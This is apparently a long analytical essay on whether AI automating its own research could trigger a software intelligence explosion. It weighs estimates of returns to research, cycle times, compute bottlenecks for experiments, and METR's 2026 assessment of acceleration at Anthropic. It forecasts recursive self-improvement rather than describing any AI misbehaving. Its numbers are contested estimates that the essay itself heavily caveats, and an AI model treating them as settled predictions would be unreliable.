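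The simulations also need a starting value for how much AI speeds up software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but by their equation software improves only about 15 times as quickly. The faster thinking contributes a factor of about 5.5, and the extra copies, which partly duplicate one another's work, a factor of about 2.8. They also cite five AI researchers, whose answers imply a speed-up of about 10 times when asked directly and 28 times when asked about each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI might already have made the easiest improvements.

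They then ran the model many times with different inputs. In each run, *r* falls as software approaches its limits and reaches zero there. "Years of progress" in their results means progress at recent rates from software and hardware together. They assume software accounts for half of this, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

The last column below gives the chance that the starting speed would be enough if it never changed. These figures do not come from their simulations.

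| Progress | Simulated chance | Chance from starting speed alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a whole year, the simulated chances are almost the same as they would be without any further acceleration or slowing, because the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The feedback matters more for short bursts. No run starts fast enough to fit ten years of progress into four months, but one in eight accelerates enough to do it.

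The median case shows why *r* alone is a poor guide to speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that thought and compute contribute equally to research, which halves the effect of extra AI labour. With their median values, each doubling of software initially takes about 97 per cent as long as the last. Someone inside the company would struggle to notice this acceleration, though they would notice the eightfold jump when AI took over the research.

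The forecast for a whole year therefore depends mainly on how much abundant AI labour would speed up research at the start. The evidence for that initial speed-up is a handful of interviews and rough calculations, and Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. They are more confident that progress could easily be three times as fast as in recent years, might be ten times as fast, and would not be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

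### How long one cycle takes

In the research equation, improvement is continuous, so every small discovery immediately makes the researchers better. In practice, a developer has to design an AI, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that these delays change which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose each cycle takes four months and squares the AI's ability on some scale, starting from 2. Ability rises to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion within 20 months. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, however rapid. But the AI completes only three cycles a year, and each adds a finite amount, so its ability remains finite at every date.

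Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many cycles before then, so the cycles must shorten fast enough to fit. In an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. If the cycles instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so computing speed would not reach infinity by any fixed date, however much progress each cycle brought.

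Ord thinks the generation time, the length of one cycle, can shorten a great deal but is very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but he expects such changes to run out unless the underlying model improves too. Better training methods take months to put into practice, and new chip-making equipment can take decades. Eth and Davidson point out that developers could use some of their gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

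He therefore expects that if each cycle improves AI by a similar percentage, growth will speed up as AI takes over research and the cycles get shorter. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth would hold steady at a much higher percentage rate, then slow as software approaches its limits.

A minimum cycle time prevents an AI's ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows very fast growth. If the shortest possible cycle were one month and each cycle doubled the AI's ability, the AI would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord warns that even making research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

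Ord's result matters more for interpreting measurements. He shows that if an AI's growth rate rose from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30, and continued in this pattern, growth would never reach infinity, although under many models those figures would be the start of a climb to infinity. An *r* above 1 over a few years is also only limited evidence of an explosion, because *r* can change later. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report the length of a cycle, because it matters so much to how an explosion would unfold.

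### What AI can do, and how efficiently

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to another simplification in the usual equation, which is that more researchers can always make up for less ability. This implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could outperform any leading AI researcher, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

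An explosion requires AI to become more efficient at research tasks and able to do more of them. If only efficiency improves, humans become the bottleneck because they still have to do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of research work can replace another, at 0.61. At that value, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent.

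If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 10,000 more. Its research output can't exceed the work of 11,000 people, however many tasks AI learns to do.

Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both values must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. The resulting *r* for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

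For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets an *r* of 3.45 for capability.

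Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Efficiency passed the threshold in 56 per cent of them, capability in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He stresses that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and it is not designed for a world in which AI does all research.

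Efficiency had the lower *r* in 80 per cent of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the more likely obstacle. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. His sources give very different rates. A study of falling prices for running AI implies that efficiency improved by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Another study, which counted only improvements that help small and large systems equally, implies about 9 per cent a year.

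The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. METR's tasks take people at most about 16 hours, according to Ord, but research projects can last for months, so Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern he found in short tasks holds for much longer ones. If long projects are disproportionately hard for AI, capability could be the real bottleneck.

### Is the feedback five to ten times too weak?

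The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

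If Naam's "stronger" refers to *r*, his claim implies a value between 0.1 and 0.2. That is far below any central estimate in the table and below Davidson and Houlden's range. The historical data are poor, but for Naam to be right, even the lowest estimate, for chess programs, would have to be four times too high.

His figure more plausibly describes the feedback while humans still do much of the research. During that period, the strength of the feedback depends both on *r* and on how much improvements in AI increase total research effort. Suppose *r* is 1, but making AI 10 per cent more efficient increases total research effort by only 1 or 2 per cent, because people remain the bottleneck. The feedback is then 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. It would strengthen as AI took over more of the work, even if *r* stayed the same.

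Naam cites evidence from OpenAI on this kind of bottleneck. Without human help, the company's models succeeded on 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell below 80 per cent on tasks that would take a person more than about 15 minutes. Naam compares this 15-minute limit with the four hours that benchmark results suggest for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. He admits that the tasks differ, but a 16-fold gap still casts doubt on forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as a substitute for real research.

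OpenAI's figures also cast doubt on Tadepalli's estimate for capability. He assumes that the length of research tasks AI can do will keep growing as fast as it has on METR's benchmark, but the models' results in July were about the same as their average for the first seven months of 2026. That is a short period, and researchers may have given better models harder work. If the length of real research tasks that AI can finish did stay flat, more efficient software would only provide more AI labour for tasks AI could already do, and human researchers would still limit how fast research goes.

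## Whether compute for experiments limits automated AI research

Even an AI that could do every task in a research job would need compute to test its ideas. If a company's stock of chips stayed the same, a million such AIs might spend most of their time waiting for results.

### What an experiment is and what it costs

An AI experiment usually compares two training runs. To test a new training method, a researcher trains one small model with it and one without it, keeps everything else the same, and checks which model performs better. If the new method does better, the researcher tries it on larger models, because results from small models do not always carry over.

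Some methods compensate for a weakness of small models, so they stop helping once models are large enough to lack that weakness. Others become unstable or slow when training runs on thousands of chips. Suppose a method saves 20 per cent of the compute needed to train a small model, and the saving shrinks by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute. A run with 10,000 times the compute would gain nothing from the method, and a still larger run would do worse with it. Conversely, a method that looks useless in a small test may be valuable in a large run.

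*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better algorithms for the main stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text, made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest models about 2.5 times as efficient. Experiments on small models alone would have undervalued much of that progress.

AI companies spend far more on compute for experiments and other development work than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for test runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, so only part of it went to experiments.

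The estimate is rough. It relies on figures OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch also had to guess the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These assumptions give a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion, but even the highest figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

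In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Shares of spending differ from shares of arithmetic performed because chips sit idle more often during experiments, as jobs fail and researchers wait between runs.

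Spending has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Such spending shows that companies find experiments valuable, but not how much a far larger research staff could achieve with the same chips. That depends on how well thinking can replace compute.

### The production function and its ceiling

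Economists often describe how easily one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity production function. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is the speed of software progress, with today's speed set to 1.
- *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the amount of thinking, both also set to 1 today.
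- α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ measures how easily thinking and compute can replace each other. They are perfect replacements if ρ is 1, and neither can do without the other if ρ is below 0.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ below 0 corresponds to a σ below 1.

A negative ρ puts a ceiling on research speed. Suppose the two weights are equal and compute stays at 1. If ρ is −0.5, L^ρ is 0.1 with 100 times as much thinking and 0.01 with 10,000 times as much. With unlimited thinking, L^ρ falls to zero and the speed is 0.5^(1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. The table shows how quickly research approaches the ceiling for several values of ρ.

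| ρ | σ | 100 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The weights change the result a great deal, although Davidson treats them as less important than ρ. When ρ is −0.2, raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to under 8.

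Research would soon slow from its ceiling, because ideas get harder to find. If β in the research equation is 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.3 times as long as the last once research effort stops growing. After five doublings, when software is 32 times as efficient, research would run at a quarter of its initial speed. If it began at a ceiling of four times today's speed, it would be back to today's speed.

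The formula also leaves out the chips needed to run AI researchers. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, each extra AI researcher leaves slightly less compute for experiments. This trade-off is already a practical question at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Epoch's argument that compute would bind

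Epoch AI estimated that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research. Its later *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that effort is probably not the only input, because research also needs data from experiments. If researchers cannot easily do without those data, research stops accelerating when the company runs short of compute.

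Part of the evidence is that compute for experiments has grown faster in AI than in any other kind of software, and so has progress, each by three- to fourfold a year. Epoch takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but says the comparison cannot show to what extent additional thinking could replace them. Staff at the leading AI companies also grew about two- to threefold a year, so the pattern could almost as easily suggest that progress depends on hiring.

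Epoch also relies on Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch says that at this value an explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson could not tell how Epoch got this limit, so he tried to reconstruct it. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and with equal weights on labour and capital, research could then go at most about six times as fast as today.

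The essay's last piece of evidence is that people have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, without an explosion of discoveries. Epoch acknowledges that this is better evidence that research tasks depend on one another than that they depend on compute. It is also out of date for AI research, since METR found in 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

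Epoch thinks people should regard a software intelligence explosion as unlikely until they have better evidence, because the inputs to production are hard to replace in many other parts of the economy. It calls its evidence low-quality and knows of no good estimate for AI research itself.

Even if compute for experiments limited research, progress would continue because companies could buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even if thinking cannot replace experiments at all, research effort could grow as fast as the supply of chips. AI could also speed up chip production, but Epoch argues that this would require using AI throughout the semiconductor industry and among its suppliers.

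### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepts that compute could limit research, but thinks the manufacturing estimate greatly overstates the limit. One of his objections is that Epoch has to extrapolate too far. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions.

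This is a serious problem for Epoch's argument. With compute fixed and equal weights, doubling the amount of thinking raises research speed by 41 per cent if ρ is 0, 40 per cent if it is −0.2 and 33 per cent if it is −1. Ordinary errors in the data could hide these differences, yet research speed has no ceiling in the first case, a ceiling of 32 times its starting level in the second and a ceiling of twice its starting level in the third. A manufacturing estimate is therefore very weak evidence about the ceiling in AI research. The objection removes a reason to expect a low ceiling but isn't evidence for a high one.

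Davidson also points out that studies covering longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0. Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. This last claim is less convincing, because finding the best way to organise research takes trial and error, and some of the trials would need compute.

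He adds that, with unlimited AIs, some could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so thought can in principle replace compute completely. He grants that nobody could do this in practice. On a fixed stock of chips, it would use more compute than it saved, because an AI uses vastly more computation to multiply two numbers by thinking than a chip uses to multiply them directly.

The manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving their quality. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. If the researchers assumed unchanged compute, that is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 that a ρ of −0.4 implies, so the manufacturing figure cannot be right for AI research. Eight guesses are thin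 evidence, but better researchers do learn more from each experiment.

Part of that advantage comes from choosing experiments well. Suppose one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and all ten use the same amount of compute. A researcher who could recognise and stop the nine failures a tenth of the way through would use the compute of 1.9 full runs instead of ten, and so could run about five times as many experiments with the same compute. A researcher who could always pick the successful experiment in advance would get ten times as many improvements, which is the most that better selection alone could achieve. Better judgement could therefore speed up research a great deal at first, but the gains would eventually stop.

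Davidson uses examples of this kind to argue that the economists' ceilings are implausibly low. He notes that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant thinking, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. But his intuition about the ceiling is weak evidence, because how much faster research could go is the question in dispute. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

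His best reply is that research needs experiments, but better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many tests on models of a given ability. The ratio of thinking to testing then stays the same, so research never approaches the ceiling, even if neither can replace the other. This requires the efficiency of training test models to improve about as fast as the efficiency of running AI researchers, and the two could easily diverge.

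A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not let a company run more of these if its best models grow more capable at the same time. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that for ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

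That history counts against the strongest version of the sceptic's answer, but not against a weaker one. Companies hired many more researchers during those years and used much more compute in total, which could have made up for having fewer large tests. OpenAI's 2024 budget was also big enough for many large tests. If the $4.5 billion not spent on final runs had all gone to experiments, it would have paid for 900 tests, each costing 1 per cent as much as the final runs combined.

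Finally, Davidson suggests that a shortage of compute would have to block every route to better AI to stop an intelligence explosion. Developers might make progress with better tools for existing models, or with data that the models generate. Some of these routes need less compute than training new models, but generating data also takes compute, and developers still have to test whether the data helps.

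He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, slightly below the 0 used in his simulations with Houlden. He says that differences within this range matter little until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. By his own formula, though, they already matter at 1,000-fold, when research goes 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2.

Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines one as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. One estimate is that algorithms have recently improved threefold each year, and at that rate the same rise would take more than ten years. He is not sure that he and Epoch disagree about the outcome.

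### Whitfill and Wu's opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing estimate with one based on data from AI companies. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace compute, and whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends on the usual condition on returns to research. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. But if they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so they think an explosion is unlikely if σ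 is below 1.

They infer the elasticity σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff. A company with an elasticity of 1 would use ten times as much compute per employee, so the split of its spending between compute and staff would stay the same. With an elasticity of 2 it would use a hundred times as much, and with an elasticity of 0.5 only about three times.

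When Whitfill and Wu measured compute directly, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between thinking and compute, so thinking could easily replace compute. They then counted near-frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs a company's research compute could support at close to the size of its largest ones. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

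The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies responded to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per employee, as they would if compute and staff were easy to substitute for each other. They did not respond to more expensive experiments by replacing them with staff. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* therefore does not move the dispute beyond the sceptic's answer to Davidson. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do.

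The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. The second estimate explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but such a close fit is almost automatic.

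The amounts may also be badly wrong. A critic calculated that their method implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2024, when it spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied, correctly, that the error would not bias the result if it was unrelated to changes in prices, but nobody has shown that it was unrelated. The other data are patchy too, since the staff counts do not separate researchers from salespeople and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

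Another weakness of the method is that it assumes companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips. Another critic guessed that Anthropic would make progress 50 per cent faster with twice as many researchers but only 18 per cent faster with twice as many chips, even though it spends more on chips. If so, what it buys depends on something other than price, such as the difficulty of hiring good people quickly.

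Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results under other assumptions, but calculating compute prices differently matters more than they suggest. It lowered the first elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, that would put the ceiling at about 300 times today's speed, high enough to allow a very fast takeoff. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the same elasticity was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could well be below 1.

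They lean towards the second version because, if the first were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. They admit that this argument is inconclusive, since both versions could be wrong. The only firm conclusion is that the answer depends on how large a test must be for researchers to trust its result.

### Returns to research with fixed compute

Limited compute can prevent an explosion even if it doesn't impose a ceiling. Historical estimates of *r*, the returns to research, include the benefit of growing compute. If only the amount of thinking grows, doubling it less than doubles total research effort.

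Ho and Whitfill estimate the size of this effect from spending. If a company chooses its inputs to get the most for its money, a 1 per cent increase in compute raises its research effort by 1 per cent times compute's share of its spending. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute's share was 59 per cent. After adjusting for staff who did not do research and for pay in stock, Ho and Whitfill get about 75 per cent, and they settle on two-thirds.

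Thinking then has a share of one-third. Doubling it while compute stays fixed multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 per cent, so Ho and Whitfill divide *r* by three. This lowers their estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition. They also calculated *r* from OpenAI's growth. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold and its training efficiency about threefold. That gives an *r* of about 0.96, which the correction reduces to 0.32.

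On these figures, AI that took over all research would speed it up at first, but the feedback would then fade. The size of the correction depends on what counts as research compute. If all of the $5 billion that Epoch attributes to OpenAI's research and development counts, compute's share is nearly 90 per cent and the corrected returns are even lower. If the shares were equal, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, the correction would divide *r* by two instead of three.

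Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute could remove the need to divide *r* by three. If software improvements reduce the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, the number of useful experiments grows along with the amount of thinking. The returns for language models could therefore be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.89, depending on how much algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a useful experiment.

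### Cunningham and colleagues on the strength of the feedback

Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine economists and researchers behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026. They ask whether better AI is enough to make AI progress accelerate while compute and human labour stay fixed. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

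- The returns to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities. On the scale they derive from the Epoch Capabilities Index, they put this at about 6.5.
- The effect of more capable AI on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

The product exceeds 1 only if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

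Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

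Accounting for compute widens the gap, because staff are only one input to research. If thinking has a one-third share, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6. That is 3 per cent per point, a fifth of what the condition requires. But each new model has probably had a larger effect on research than the last, so an average over more than a year understates the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

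They also consider whether better algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. In an extreme case, a model's ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases.

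The evidence that progress has favoured large models fits this picture, but companies' incentives could also explain it. Companies have been building ever larger models, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that suit them. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. How many such methods they would find is unknown, because the best-funded companies have had little reason to look for them.

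A shortage of good ideas, as well as of compute, could limit automated AI research. METR measured how well AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, including compute for experiments. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 per 1 per cent gain. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that the agents ran out of good ideas before money for experiments limited them.

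Cunningham and colleagues list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against acceleration, but call Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure them inconclusive.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill want companies to assign large and small compute budgets to researchers at random. The difference in how many useful algorithms the two groups found would show how much compute matters. Random assignment avoids a problem in company records, where the best researchers may also get the most compute.

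They also propose testing the same algorithms at many sizes. If the methods that perform best in small tests nearly always perform best in large ones, researchers can skip most near-frontier experiments, and Davidson's best reply holds. The final check would require a training run as large as those of the leading companies, so very few organisations could run it.

Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both compute and labour. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

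The survey would be cheap, but it could not measure the ceiling, because managers would have to tell a 41 per cent gain from a 33 per cent one to distinguish a research process with no ceiling from one that can never more than double its speed. An experiment with AI labour is more promising, because a company can run 100 times as many agents but cannot hire 100 times as many people. With 100 times as much labour and the same compute, research would go 10 times as fast if ρ were 0, 6 times as fast if it were −0.2 and only twice as fast if it were −1. Even a crude experiment could detect differences that large if the agents could stand in for human researchers. If the agents' gains levelled off as quickly as they did on NanoGPT, the experiment would measure the limits of the agents, not of compute.

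## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A randomised experiment would be a better test of whether AI is speeding up AI research, but company records already exist. They can show whether a company's AI is improving faster than it used to, though it is harder to work out how much of the extra speed comes from AI.

The calculation needs three numbers: how fast AI is improving now, how fast it improved before, and how fast it would be improving now if nobody used AI to develop it. Researchers can get the first two from test scores, but they have to estimate the third because it describes a situation that never happened.

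Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 19, so progress is 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80 per cent of the nine extra points, the models would gain 11.8 points a year without it. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6, and the rest of the increase comes from something else, such as hiring or a new training method.

### Code, surveys and automated tasks

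AI companies' figures about their own use of AI usually don't measure the pace of progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. But that share could reach 100 per cent without speeding anything up if engineers would have written the same code just as quickly.

The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple version of this reasoning, code has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output, so eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). With a weight of one-quarter, output is multiplied by 1.7.

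Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before 2025. If AI used twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise would count as only fourfold, and the first result would fall from 2 to about 1.6. He notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no one else did.

Staff at Anthropic give higher estimates. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its researchers' median estimate in February 2026 was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, the average estimate was four times. The Indian Express reports that by October, staff put the figure for the best internal model at about 12 times, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted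 with emoji, and METR treated it as very weak evidence.

People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR (2026), AI from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. Newer models seem to speed them up, but the trial has become unreliable because some developers refused to take part or kept some of their work out of it. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured.

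Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for never making clear what its fourfold figure meant and for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey. The essay still describes careful surveys as one of the best ways to measure AI's effect on research staff, especially for models that outsiders cannot use.

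Even accurate answers would not measure the pace of progress, because research also needs compute. If thinking has the one-third share that Ho and Whitfill estimate, and compute for experiments stays fixed, researchers who are 12 times as productive raise research effort by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The October polls could therefore be compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace, if both the polls and the one-third share are about right.

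Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used ratings by its own models to put this share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without taking up anyone's time, and people moved to the remaining tasks, Davidson's formula 1/(1 − *x*) implies the company would get about 1.35 times as much done. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent.

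The first 26 per cent may also be the easiest to automate. Anthropic found that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but was much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. If choosing goals is the bottleneck, automating the rest of the work will help less and less.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it between 12 August and 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse data.

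*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's list of the information it could see. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the compute used for training, staff numbers, and documents on what AI had contributed by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not try the unreleased models and did not ask to.

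Access to unreleased models mattered because Anthropic had finished training three of them, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. To compare them with public models, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees could start using each one.

METR's main estimate, that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

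METR also considered evidence other than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### A lasting change or a single jump

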